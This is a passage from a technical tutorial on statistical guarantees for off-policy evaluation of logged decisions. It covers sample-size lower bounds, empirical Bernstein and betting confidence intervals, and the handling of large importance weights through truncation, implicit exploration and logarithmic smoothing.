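In information terms, each such record contributes a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 8ε², and all other records contribute nothing. By a standard result, the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the chance of choosing the wrong coin when the first is true, plus the chance when the second is true, is at least half of e to the power −8 n p_min ε². If both chances are to be at most δ, then approximately

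$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln\big(1/(4\delta)\big)}{8\,p_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2}$$

This bound depends on p_min, ε and δ in the same way as the sufficient number, so no method can work in general with only 1/ε² or 1/p_min records. For ε = δ = 0.05 and p_min = 0.1, it gives 800. The inequality is loose, and a normal approximation for the better of the two guesses puts the necessary number at about 2,700. The plain estimate is guaranteed to be this accurate with 30,000 or more records. Subtracting the half reduces that to 7,600, which is less than three times the approximate minimum.

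The result is similar for rare rewards. Distinguishing a click rate of 0.9% from 1.1% at the same confidence takes about 27,000 showings of the article, or 270,000 records at p_min = 0.1, compared with 762,000 in the earlier table.

The two-coin example accounts for the factor 1/(p_min ε²) but not for ln|Π|, which requires many kinds of visitor. Suppose there are m equally common kinds, or contexts. In each context, the site can show a familiar article, whose click rate is known to be 1/2, or an unfamiliar one, which the log shows with probability p_min. The unfamiliar article's click rate is 1/2 + 8ε in some contexts and 1/2 − 8ε in others, but we don't know which contexts have which rate. The candidate class Π contains every way of choosing one article per context, so |Π| = 2^m.

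Suppose a method estimates all 2^m policy values to within ε. Picking the policy with the highest estimate then loses at most 2ε. Choosing the wrong article in one context lowers a policy's value by 8ε/m, so the chosen policy can be wrong in at most a quarter of the contexts. To be right in the other three quarters, the method needs the unfamiliar article to be shown at least a constant times 1/ε² times in a typical context. Each context gets only n p_min/m of these showings on average, so n must be at least proportional to m/(p_min ε²), where m ≈ 1.44 ln|Π|.

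The constant in this argument is small. With ε = 0.01, each context needs about 17 showings, or 170 records at p_min = 0.1, and the total exceeds the two-coin requirement only beyond about 390 contexts. The argument shows that the requirement must grow with ln|Π| for rich classes, but not how large it is for a list of a thousand policies.

*On The Statistical Complexity of Offline Decision-Making* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) proves a general theorem with a similar construction. Its hard cases use d contexts, where d measures the flexibility of the class of reward models. In the setting that corresponds to bounded weights, the theorem implies that any method of learning from a log has an expected loss of order √(Cd/n) on some problem, where C is a measure of coverage that never exceeds the largest weight. A target loss of ε therefore again requires n of order Cd/ε². The theorem's printed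 minimum for n is undefined in this setting, so the theorem supports the scaling better than it supports any particular number.

### When the rewards are predictable

The two-coin argument relies on clicks being random. If rewards have little noise, other methods can need far fewer records than importance sampling does. Li, Munos and Szepesvári (2014), in *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation*, study this for a single context. They look at the smallest mean squared error that any method can guarantee over all reward distributions of a given kind, the minimax risk. They prove that it is at least

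$$\frac14\max\Big(\max_{B}\,\pi(B)^2\,\Pr(\text{no action in } B \text{ appears in the log}),\ \ \frac{\mathbb{E}[w^2s^2]}{n}\Big)$$

for mean rewards between 0 and 1. Here B is any set of actions, π(B) is the probability that the policy takes one of them, and E[w²s²] is the reward noise from the variance formula. The factor 1/4 on the noise term disappears as n grows. In terms of sample size, a root mean squared error of ε requires n of at least E[w²s²]/(4ε²).

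The other term accounts for actions missing from the log by chance, and it remains even if rewards are perfectly predictable. For a policy that always takes an action with logging probability 0.01, a log of 100 records lacks that action with probability 37%, so every method has a root mean squared error of at least 0.30 in some case. This is another reason the condition N > 1/p_min can't be enough.

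The importance-sampling estimate has mean squared error σ²/n, where σ² also includes the action term, the variance from the random choice of actions in the log. Li, Munos and Szepesvári show that this term can be arbitrarily larger than the noise. For example, suppose the policy always takes an action that was chosen with probability 0.01 in the log, every visitor shown that action clicks, and the log has 10,000 records. The importance-sampling estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.10, because the number of records with that action varies around 100. Averaging the clicks over those records gives exactly 1, except in the negligibly unlikely case that there are none.

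An alternative to importance sampling, which Li, Munos and Szepesvári call the regression estimator, averages the logged rewards for each action and weights each average by the new policy's probability of taking that action. This is equivalent to importance sampling with each action's observed frequency in place of its true logging probability. On long logs, its worst-case error matches the best possible. On short logs with many actions, it can be worse than the best method by a factor that grows with the number of actions, because it assigns a reward of 0 to every action missing from the log. They left open whether a single method could come close to the minimum worst-case error in all cases. *Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) later determined this minimum, called the minimax risk, for a single context up to constant factors.

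These savings depend on seeing the same context many times. Where contexts rarely repeat, the lower bound of Wang and colleagues applies. To prove it, they suppose that every visitor is different and that one toss of a biased coin has fixed in advance how each visitor would respond to an article. The rewards then have no noise, but because no visitor comes twice, the log looks exactly like a series of coin tosses. A method that knows nothing about the pattern of responses can't distinguish this predictable world from a noisy one, so the two-coin argument applies again.

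Their theorem covers the cases in between by sorting combinations of context and action by how common they are. For combinations with probability above the order of 1/(n log n), only the reward noise contributes to the lower bound. For rarer ones, the largest possible reward also contributes, multiplied by the squared weight. If all contexts are rare in this sense, no method improves on importance sampling by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

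Real logs usually mix the two situations. A news site sees the same broad groups of visitors every day, but a context that includes location, browsing history and the time of the visit almost never recurs exactly. Whether the site needs fewer records than the table shows then depends on how well it can predict clicks from these details. A guarantee made in advance can't rely on good predictions, so it is safer to plan with the sample sizes in the table.

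## What if the variance has to be estimated from the same log?

Bernstein's inequality needs σ², which depends on unknown click rates. σ² is never more than 1/p_min, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a site picks one of ten articles uniformly at random, and 5% of visitors click on the article that a new policy would show them. The variance of one weighted reward is then about 0.5, while 1/p_min is 10. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, Bernstein's inequality gives an error bound of 0.087 using 1/p_min and 0.020 using the true variance.

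The log itself contains 10,000 weighted rewards, so we can compute their sample variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(w_i r_i - \hat V(\pi)\big)^2$$

We can't simply replace σ² with σ̂², because σ̂² is also random. If a log contains too few of the rare, heavily weighted clicks, both the estimate and the sample variance will be too low, so the interval will be too narrow when the estimate is furthest below the true value.

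### The empirical Bernstein inequality

Maurer and Pontil prove a version of Bernstein's inequality that allows for the randomness of σ̂². Theirs applies to numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing each weighted reward by the largest possible weight, b = 1/p_min, brings it into that range, and multiplying the result by b afterwards gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$V(\pi) - \hat V(\pi) \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2\hat\sigma^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3\,p_{\min}(n-1)}$$

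The same bound holds for overestimates. A guarantee in both directions takes δ/2 for each, which turns ln(2/δ) into ln(4/δ).

The proof first bounds the true standard deviation. The sample variance of bounded numbers fluctuates little when the true variance is small, and Maurer and Pontil show that

$$\Pr\big(\sigma^2 - \hat\sigma^2 > t\big) \le \exp\!\left(-\frac{(n-1)\,t^2}{2b^2\sigma^2}\right)$$

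Setting the right-hand side to δ/2 and solving for σ gives, except with probability δ/2,

$$\sigma \le \hat\sigma + b\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n-1}}$$

The one-sided Bernstein inequality, applied with the remaining δ/2, has a variance term σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/n) and a range term b ln(2/δ)/(3n). Replacing σ with its upper bound adds at most 2b ln(2/δ)/(n − 1). Since 2 + 1/3 = 7/3, the new range term is 7b ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)), and six sevenths of it comes from having to estimate the variance.

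For a candidate class Π, both steps must hold for every policy, so the logarithm in a two-sided guarantee becomes ln(4|Π|/δ). With 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, it is 11.3, compared with 10.6 when the variance is known.

In the example, the two-sided error bound for a single policy is 0.031, about a third of the safe bound and 1.5 times the bound with the true variance. Splitting δ unevenly tightens it slightly. Both directions use the same bound on σ, so we can give that bound a tenth of δ and each direction 45%. The logarithm in the variance term then falls from 4.38 to 3.79, while the range term stays the same.

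A limit on the variance can give a narrower interval than the sample variance does. For clicks and a deterministic policy under uniform logging, the limit σ² ≤ V(π)/p_min is almost exact. Solving for V with this limit, as in the previous section, here gives an interval from 0.033 to 0.075, while the empirical Bernstein interval runs from 0.019 to 0.081. The sample variance is more useful when large weights are possible but rare. For the policy that differs from the old one on 0.1% of visits, a log of a million records gives an error bound of 0.0017 with the sample variance and 0.0062 with V(π)/p_min.

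### Why the range term has to stay

The usual normal-approximation interval adds 1.96 σ̂/√n on either side of the estimate and has no range term. Suppose a policy always takes an action that the logging policy took with probability 0.001. With probability 0.61, a log of 500 records doesn't contain that action. In that case every weighted reward is 0, so the estimate and the sample variance are both 0, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 even if every visitor would have clicked.

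The two-sided empirical Bernstein bound for the same log is 7 × 4.38 × 1,000/(3 × 499), or about 20. Policy values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound correctly excludes none of them.

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar collapse in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, a large comparison of confidence intervals for medical imaging models. When a statistic takes the same value on every sample drawn, the interval shrinks to a point, which they call misleading because it hides the uncertainty due to unobserved data. They also note that intervals from Hoeffding's and the empirical Bernstein inequality have at least the stated coverage at any sample size.

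The normal approximation can also fail when the log contains some of the rare clicks. If p_min is 0.01, 5% of visitors click and the log has 10,000 records, a deterministic policy has five matching clicks on average. The nominal 95% interval then contains the true value in only about 87% of logs. Nearly all the failures come from logs with two or fewer matching clicks, where the interval ends below the true value.

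Any valid method needs some kind of range term. If the policy's value is v, a log of n records contains no matching click with probability (1 − p_min v)^n. Whenever this probability exceeds δ, an interval with coverage 1 − δ must include v on such a log, so the interval must extend up to about ln(1/δ)/(p_min n), or 1 if that is smaller. With p_min = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, it takes about 3,000 records without a matching click to rule out a value of 1. With the empirical Bernstein bound, it takes about 10,000, so the constant in that bound's range term is larger than necessary.

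In some applications the range term is nearly the whole bound. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use the rescaled inequality to bound the probability that a controlled system fails, such as a car with adaptive cruise control hitting the car in front. They simulate mostly starting conditions that are likely to end in failure and reweight the results. The weighted outcomes have a small variance, and in the cruise-control simulations the bound approached the true failure probability at a rate close to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for a standard bound without reweighting.

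### Can the sample variance show that the log is long enough?

Analysts often collect data until the estimated variance of the importance-sampling estimate, roughly σ̂²/n, falls below some tolerance. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, prove that this test is unsound. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the test passes with high probability whatever the logging and new distributions are, as long as the average squared reward under the new one is at most 1, which is always true for rewards between 0 and 1. But the sample size needed for an accurate estimate can be arbitrarily large, so passing the test doesn't show that the log is long enough.

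The theorem has little direct practical use, because its limit on that sample size is about 10^303 for a tolerance of 0.1. Their example is more useful. They draw the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweight it to a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Every reward is 1, so the true value is 1. The estimated standard deviation stayed fairly small up to a million draws and was a misleading measure of the actual error. The true second moment of the weights is 1.16^100, or about 2.8 million, so the true standard deviation of the estimate after a million draws is about 1.7.

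A small sample variance is thus necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. The empirical Bernstein inequality is consistent with this because its range term contains the largest possible weight. In the coin example that weight is about 4 × 10^14, so the bound stays uninformative for any log one could collect.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², has the same weakness. Suppose a new policy follows the old one half the time and otherwise takes an action that the old policy takes with probability 0.001. The weight is 500.5 on that action and 0.5 on every other. If a log of 500 records misses the action, all the weights are equal and the effective sample size is 500, the highest possible. The true second moment of the weights, S, is about 251, so n/S is about 2.

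Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest a different diagnostic, the largest weight as a share of the sum of all weights, averaged over repeated simulated samples. They treat a value below some threshold, such as 0.01, as a sign that the sample is large enough. In the coin example, this diagnostic detected the problem at small sample sizes. But they give a counterexample, nearly identical to the half-and-half policy, in which the share becomes small long before the estimate is accurate.

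Two checks catch the problem with the half-and-half policy. First, weights average 1 under the logging policy, but in a log without the rare action they average 0.5, which shows that half of the new policy's behaviour is missing. Second, the site can compute S from the two policies' probabilities, as described earlier, which gives 251 even if the rare action never appears. This calculation still misses contexts that are absent from the log.

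None of these weight-based measures accounts for rewards. A deterministic policy with p_min = 0.01 and 10,000 records has an effective sample size of about 100, but if 5% of visitors click, the estimate depends on about five clicks.

### Penalising policies with a high variance

When candidates have very different variances, the one with the highest estimate may just be the most uncertain. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies and 10,000 records from a site that picks uniformly among ten articles, one deterministic policy has an estimate of 0.070. The cautious candidate, which follows its own rule on only 10% of visits, has an estimate of 0.052. The empirical Bernstein bound for the whole list gives a lower limit of 0.004 for the first policy and 0.036 for the second.

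Choosing the policy whose interval has the highest lower end gives a better guarantee than choosing the one with the highest estimate. The earlier argument for the highest estimate still applies, with each policy's own error bound in place of ε. If all the bounds hold, the loss is at most twice the error bound of the best policy, so this limit no longer depends on the error bound of the chosen policy.

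Maurer and Pontil call the general method sample variance penalisation. They justify it by its guarantees, in response to the objection that a high-variance candidate is as likely to be underestimated as overestimated. If some best candidate has zero variance, the loss from their method shrinks as 1/n, and they give a case of this kind in which choosing by the plain average can't do better than 1/√n.

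Swaminathan and Joachims apply the idea to logged decisions under the name counterfactual risk minimisation. In terms of rewards, their method looks for the policy that maximises

$$\hat V(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\hat\sigma_\pi^2}{n}}$$

They choose λ by testing on held-out data and cap the weights, which the next section explains. In their 2015 experiments on classifying items with several labels each, the method generalised substantially better than earlier methods.

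A flexible policy class may contain a policy that never picks any logged action. Its weights are all 0, so its estimate and sample variance are 0 too. With rewards between 0 and 1, an estimate of 0 is the worst possible, so the method rejects the policy. If the log contains losses instead, with 1 for no click and 0 for a click, an estimated loss of 0 with no variance is the best possible score. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore shift the losses so that the worst outcome counts as 0.

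Subtracting one half from every reward, as in the previous section, creates the same problem, because a policy that never chooses the logged actions gets an estimate of 0.5 with zero variance. On a site where 5% of visitors click, that policy would rank first. Too large a λ has a similar effect even with rewards between 0 and 1, since that policy's score stays at 0 while every other policy's falls below it. As a rule of thumb, Swaminathan and Joachims keep λ small enough that the logging policy's score stays above 0.

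The penalty favours policies close to the old one, so it may reject an unfamiliar policy that is better. The penalty makes little difference if all the candidates are deterministic and the log is uniform, because they then have similar variances.

### Intervals from betting

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, avoid the separate bound on the variance. They treat each possible value of the mean as a claim and bet against it. Divide the weighted rewards by b to get numbers X between 0 and 1, and let m be the claimed mean of X. A bettor starts with a capital of 1, and each record multiplies it by

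$$1+\lambda_i\,(X_i-m)$$

The bettor chooses λ_i before seeing record i, making it positive to bet that the mean is above m and negative to bet that it is below. If m is correct, X_i − m has expected value 0, so the expected capital stays at 1 whatever the strategy. By Markov's inequality, the capital then reaches 2/δ with probability at most δ/2. The interval is the set of m for which neither a bettor on a higher mean nor a bettor on a lower mean has reached a capital of 2/δ.

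In the example with ten articles, 10,000 records and 50 matching clicks, the estimate is 0.05. A bettor can test a value of 0.10, which means m = 0.01, by using λ = −0.5. This multiplies the capital by 1.005 on each record without a click and by 0.505 on each click, so the bettor ends with about 5 million. That exceeds 2/δ = 40, so the interval excludes 0.10. For a value of 0.07, the best constant bet yields only about 24, so the interval includes 0.07.

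Hoeffding's and Bernstein's intervals are betting intervals with particular bets, as *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023) points out. Betting is tighter because it can use a different bet against each candidate mean m. If every weighted reward is either 0 or b, we can fix in advance, for each m, the constant bet that works best at the edge of the interval. The result is the kl inequality in Seldin's textbook, which he describes as almost the tightest possible for such data.

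The table compares this interval with the others for a deterministic policy and δ = 0.05. The last column uses the true variance, which is unknown in practice.

| Log | Matching clicks | Bernstein with σ² ≤ 1/p_min | Empirical Bernstein | Betting | Bernstein with true σ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_min = 0.1, 10,000 records | 50 | 0 to 0.137 | 0.019 to 0.081 | 0.033 to 0.072 | 0.030 to 0.070 |
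| p_min = 0.1, 10,000 records | 500 | 0.413 to 0.587 | 0.425 to 0.575 | 0.443 to 0.561 | 0.440 to 0.560 |
| p_min = 0.01, 10,000 records | 5 | 0 to 0.334 | 0 to 0.218 | 0.011 to 0.137 | 0 to 0.123 |
| p_min = 0.01, 1 million records | 500 | 0.023 to 0.077 | 0.042 to 0.058 | 0.044 to 0.056 | 0.044 to 0.056 |

The betting interval is about 40% narrower than the empirical Bernstein interval when the log has 50 matching clicks or fewer, and about 20% narrower with 500. It is roughly as narrow as Bernstein's interval with the true variance. Its advantage over the empirical Bernstein interval shrinks further on very long logs. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also derive a closed-form empirical Bernstein interval. For long logs, its width depends on ln(2/δ), while the width of Maurer and Pontil's depends on ln(4/δ). This makes it 8% narrower at δ = 0.05, and 2% narrower when that δ is divided among a million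 candidates.

When policies randomise, the weighted rewards take many different values, and fixed bets don't use their variance. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend a capped bet of about √(2 ln(2/δ)/(nσ̂²)), where σ̂² is the sample variance of the earlier X values only. In their simulations, the resulting intervals were much narrower than Maurer and Pontil's, especially for skewed data with low variance. The interval depends on the order of the records and has to be found by numerical search. The guarantee also holds if the analyst looks at the data repeatedly, which matters for logs that are still growing.

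### Sharper bounds on the variance itself

A bound on σ² is also useful for planning. Suppose the 10,000 records with 50 matching clicks are a pilot, and the site wants a longer log with an error of at most 0.01. With the safe limit 1/p_min, it needs about 740,000 records. Maurer and Pontil's bound on the standard deviation implies that σ² is at most 0.90 with 95% confidence, which reduces the number to about 69,000. As with any planning limit, the final analysis must not reuse this bound.

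Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Sharp Empirical Bernstein Inequalities for the Variance of Bounded Random Variables*, tighten this step. Maurer and Pontil's bound uses a worst-case limit on how much the sample variance fluctuates, while Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas estimate the fluctuation from the data. For long samples, their interval for the variance is at most half as wide as Maurer and Pontil's. The leading term of their formula lowers the limit on σ² in the pilot to 0.67, and the longer log then needs about 52,000 records.

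The gain is smaller for estimating a policy's value. Putting the sharper limit into Bernstein's inequality would lower the error in the table's first row from 0.031 to about 0.026, which is still larger than the error from betting in either direction.

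## What can be done when a few weights are enormous?

Weights grow quickly when one record covers a series of decisions. Suppose an online course has 100 steps, and at each step a fair coin decides whether the student gets a video or an exercise. The reward is 1 if the student passes the final exam and 0 otherwise. We want to know what share of students would pass if the course instead picked an exercise with probability 0.6. The sequence of 100 choices counts as a single action, so its weight is the product of the weights of the choices. Each exercise multiplies it by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and each video by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

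| Exercises | Weight | Chance of at least this many, old policy | Chance of at least this many, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.13 | 54% | 98% |
| 60 | 7.5 | 2.8% | 54% |
| 70 | 432 | 0.004% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 83 million | 8 × 10⁻³¹ | 7 × 10⁻²³ |

The average squared weight of a single choice is (1.2² + 0.8²)/2 = 1.04, and the choices are independent, so the second moment S is a moderate 1.04^100, or about 50. But the largest weight, which appears in Bernstein's range term, is 1.2^100, or about 8.3 × 10⁷. With ε = δ = 0.05, the variance term requires about 149,000 records and the range term about 4 billion, 27,000 times as many. The extra records protect only against a student who gets 100 exercises in a row, and the chance that any of 4 billion students does so is about 3 × 10⁻²¹.

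### How many records are really necessary?

Chatterjee and Diaconis measure the distance between the two policies by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln w under the new policy. For the course it is 100 × (0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8) = 2.01. They prove that, under a condition explained below, about exp(KL) records are necessary and sufficient. Here exp(KL) is 7.5, which is the weight of a typical student under the new policy, one with 60 exercises.

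Their theorem has two halves. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0 and rewards lie in [0, 1], then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\hat V - V| \;\le\; e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr_\pi\big(\ln w > \mathrm{KL} + t/2\big)}$$

If instead n = exp(KL − t), the estimate can fail even when every reward is 1 and the true value is therefore 1. For any η between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\big(\hat V \ge 1-\eta\big) \;\le\; e^{-t/2} + \frac{\Pr_\pi(\ln w \le \mathrm{KL} - t/2)}{1-\eta}$$

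Both halves follow from splitting the weights at a threshold a. The first half uses a = exp(KL + t/2). Records with weights below a have a second moment of at most a, so their average has a standard deviation of at most √(a/n) = e^(−t/4). Larger weights matter little if the new policy rarely produces them. The second half uses a = exp(KL − t/2). Because weights average 1 under the logging policy, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of any of the n records having a weight above a is at most n/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the estimate uses only smaller weights, which account for only a small part of the new policy's behaviour.

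The condition is that both probabilities under the new policy are small, which means that ln w must stay close to its average. In a course with N steps, KL grows in proportion to N but the standard deviation of ln w grows only in proportion to √N, so the condition holds for very long courses. With 1,000 steps, exp(KL) is 5.6 × 10⁸ and S is 1.1 × 10¹⁷, so a sample size based on the variance is far larger than necessary. Chatterjee and Diaconis make the same point with coin-tossing sequences like this one.

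With 100 steps, the standard deviation of ln w is 1.99, as large as the KL divergence, and there is no sharp cut-off near 7.5 records. The first half of the theorem requires about 10 million records to guarantee an average error of 0.05, but by a variance calculation 20,200 are enough. The second half rules out very little, since even for a log with one record it allows a 97% probability that the estimate is 0.5 or more.

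Sanz-Alonso and Wang use S in place of exp(KL), which is a stricter criterion because S is never smaller than exp(KL). They show that n much larger than S is sufficient for every bounded reward, and that with far fewer records than S, the estimate is misleading for some reward pattern. For example, suppose students pass if they get at most 64 exercises, as 82% would under the new policy. In a log of 50 records, there is a 92% chance that nobody got more than 64. Every student in the log then passes, and the estimate that Sanz-Alonso and Wang study, which divides by the sum of the weights, is exactly 1 instead of 0.82.

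They also prove that, for a series of increasingly hard problems, a sample that grows slightly faster than S is sufficient and one that grows slightly slower fails. This result requires the variance of the weights under the new policy to stay below S². For the course, that variance is about 32 times S², and Sanz-Alonso and Wang acknowledge that the condition may fail in high-dimensional problems.

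Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study estimates of the probability of a rare event. They find that with too few samples the estimate either is zero or settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the rare one.

Neither criterion gives a usable confidence interval. The KL theorem bounds the average error, and converting that into a probability bound with Markov's inequality makes the error bound grow as 1/δ. Chatterjee and Diaconis also did not try to find the best constants. The S criterion bounds the mean squared error, so Chebyshev's inequality gives an error bound that grows as 1/√δ. A guarantee for a long list of candidates needs an error bound that grows with ln(1/δ) instead.

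### Underestimates are easier to bound than overestimates

For underestimates, S alone is enough. A weighted reward Z = w × r is never negative, and for any y ≥ 0, e^(−y) ≤ 1 − y + y²/2. With any positive λ,

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda Z}] \;\le\; 1 - \lambda V + \tfrac12\lambda^2\,\mathbb{E}[Z^2] \;\le\; e^{-\lambda V + \lambda^2 S/2}$$

The rest of the argument is the same as for Bernstein's inequality, and the best λ gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

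$$V - \hat V \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{2S\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

The range term for underestimates, already small in Bernstein's inequality, disappears. In a log of 100,000 students, the estimate is at most 0.061 too low with probability at least 0.975. The corresponding Bernstein bound for overestimates is about 1,000.

No comparable bound exists for overestimates. Suppose a log of 10,000 records contains a certain action with probability 10⁻⁷ per record, and a new policy takes it with probability 0.0022. Users always click on this action and never on any other, so the new policy's true value is 0.0022. S is about 50, as in the course. The action appears in 0.1% of logs, with a weight of about 22,000, and the estimate is then at least 2.2. If the bound for underestimates also held for overestimates, then with δ = 0.0001 the error would exceed 0.3 in at most 0.01% of logs, but here it does so in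 0.1%.

Metelli, Russo and Restelli prove in *Subgaussian and Differentiable Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* that this is a general limit. For some pairs of policies, the error of the plain estimate is at least about √((S − 1)/(δn)) with probability at least δ. Chebyshev's inequality therefore has the right dependence on δ, and replacing 1/δ with ln(1/δ) in a bound that uses only S requires a different estimate. Their theorem also covers cases where S is infinite and the error shrinks more slowly than 1/√n.

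### Truncation

The simplest change is to replace every weight above a threshold M by M:

$$\hat V_M(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \min(w_i, M)\, r_i$$

This estimate is too low on average, and the bias is at most the average of the weight that we cut off, (w − M)⁺, which is w − M if w exceeds M and 0 otherwise. A square is never negative, so

$$0 \le \frac{(w-2M)^2}{4M} = \frac{w^2}{4M} - w + M$$

Hence w − M ≤ w²/(4M) for every w, and the bias is at most S/(4M). The variance of a truncated weighted reward is at most S, because truncation only makes the squares smaller, and its range is M. Bernstein's inequality then gives

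$$|\hat V_M - V| \;\le\; \underbrace{\frac{S}{4M}}_{\text{bias}} + \sqrt{\frac{2SL}{n}} + \underbrace{\frac{ML}{3n}}_{\text{range}}$$

A larger M reduces the bias and increases the range term. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

$$M = \sqrt{\frac{3Sn}{4L}}$$

Each of them is then 0.29√(SL/n), and the variance term is 1.41√(SL/n). The total is just under

$$2\sqrt{\frac{SL}{n}}$$

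The required sample size no longer depends on the largest weight. For a target error ε, a log of n ≥ 4SL/ε² records is enough, so S replaces 1/p_min in the sample-size formula and the constant grows by a factor of about 2. With L = ln(2|Π|/δ), the guarantee holds for every candidate policy in Π at once, and each policy can have its own S and M.

We can tighten this bound. The bias only lowers the estimate, so it can't contribute to an overestimate. For underestimates, we can drop the range term by the argument in the last section. Only one of the two smaller terms remains in each direction, and the error is at most 1.71√(SL/n).

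For 100,000 students and δ = 0.05, the truncation threshold M is 1,013. Truncation changes only the weights of students with 73 or more exercises, and 79% of logs contain no such students. In those logs, the truncated and plain estimates are equal, but the guaranteed error is 0.074 for the truncated estimate and about 1,000 for the plain one. To guarantee an error of 0.05, we need 216,000 records with truncation and 4 billion without it. The actual bias from truncation is at most 0.0022, while the bound S/(4M) is 0.012.

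We can calculate the exact limit on the bias, the average of (w − M)⁺, from the two policies without any reward data. Using this limit sometimes allows a much smaller M. In the earlier example of one rare context, an exception for one visitor in 10,000 raised the error bound from 0.087 to 0.21. Truncating at M = 10 affects only that visitor, adds a bias of at most 0.0001 and brings the bound back to 0.087.

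The threshold M depends on S, or on a safe upper limit for it. If the limit is too high, the error bound is still valid but larger than necessary. The site must not choose M by comparing the resulting estimates, because that is another selection on the log. *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) finds that for rewards between 0 and 1 it is better to truncate the product w × r than the weight. The argument above still holds, and a large weight with a small reward may then need no truncation.

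### Adding a constant to the denominator

Gabbianelli and colleagues study a different change, called implicit exploration. It adds a small positive number γ to every logging probability:

$$\hat V_\gamma(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\mu(a_i|x_i)+\gamma}\, r_i$$

No weight can now exceed 1/γ. The name refers to the effect, which is similar to that of a logging policy that explored a little more. The estimate is again too low on average, by exactly γC_γ(π), where

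$$C_\gamma(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_a \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\mu(a|x)+\gamma}\,\bar r(x,a)\Big]$$

This is the reward-weighted version of the policy coverage ratio, with γ in the denominator.

The bound on overestimates is surprisingly simple. Let Z̃ be the modified weighted reward of one record and Z the ordinary one. Since π(a|x) × r is at most 1, multiplying γ by it can only reduce the denominator:

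$$\tilde Z = \frac{\pi r}{\mu+\gamma} \;\le\; \frac{\pi r}{\mu+\gamma\pi r} = \frac{Z}{1+\gamma Z} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1+2\gamma Z)}{2\gamma}$$

The last step is a standard inequality for the logarithm. Taking exponentials removes the logarithm, so the average of e^(2γZ̃) is at most 1 + 2γV, which is at most e^(2γV). Markov's inequality, applied to the product over all records, then gives

$$\hat V_\gamma(\pi) - V(\pi) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{2\gamma n}\quad\text{for every }\pi\in\Pi$$

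with probability at least 1 − δ. The right-hand side contains neither a variance nor a largest weight, and it is the same for every policy. For underestimates, Gabbianelli and colleagues add 2γC_γ(π) to it.

They then choose the policy π̂ with the highest modified estimate. If π* is the best policy in the class, the two bounds together limit the loss:

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{L}{\gamma n} + 2\gamma\, C_\gamma(\pi^*)$$

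With γ = √(L/n), this bound becomes (2C_γ(π*) + 1)√(L/n). It depends on the coverage of the best policy only, and not on p_min, so the other candidates may take actions that almost never appear in the log.

On a log with moderate weights, this bound is no better than Bernstein's inequality. With 1,000 deterministic candidates, ten articles picked uniformly, 10,000 records and a best policy worth 0.5, γ is 0.033, no candidate's estimate is more than 0.016 too high, and the loss is at most 0.28, compared with 0.235 from Bernstein's inequality. If the site instead shows some articles with probability 0.0001 and the best policy never picks them, the limit of 0.28 stays the same as long as the best policy's choices keep their probability of 0.1, while a range term that covers every candidate grows a thousandfold.

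Implicit exploration fails on the course. Every sequence of 100 choices has a logging probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so adding any reasonable γ makes every weight, and therefore the estimate, practically 0, whatever share of students passed. Gabbianelli and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't match the best possible for randomised policies. An intermediate quantity in their proof, Z/(1 + γZ), avoids the problem because it depends on the weight instead of the logging probability, and it satisfies the same bound on overestimates.

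### Logarithmic smoothing

The last quantity in that chain of inequalities is also a usable estimate, and Sakhi and colleagues arrive at it by searching for the estimator with the tightest bound of a certain family. In terms of rewards, it is

$$\hat V_\lambda(\pi) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\ln(1+\lambda\, w_i r_i)}{\lambda}$$

Small weighted rewards hardly change, and large ones grow only logarithmically. For the course with 100,000 students, a suitable λ is 0.00085. A passing student with a weight of 100 then counts as 96, one with a weight of 1,000 as 723, and one with the maximum weight of 83 million as 13,000.

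Both error bounds take one line each. Write Z̃ for one smoothed reward, so that e^(λZ̃) = 1 + λZ. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\tilde Z}] = 1+\lambda V \le e^{\lambda V}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[e^{-\lambda\tilde Z}] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{1+\lambda Z}\Big] = 1-\lambda V+\lambda^2 S_\lambda \le e^{-\lambda V+\lambda^2S_\lambda}$$

where S_λ is the average of Z²/(1 + λZ), which is never larger than S. Markov's inequality turns these into

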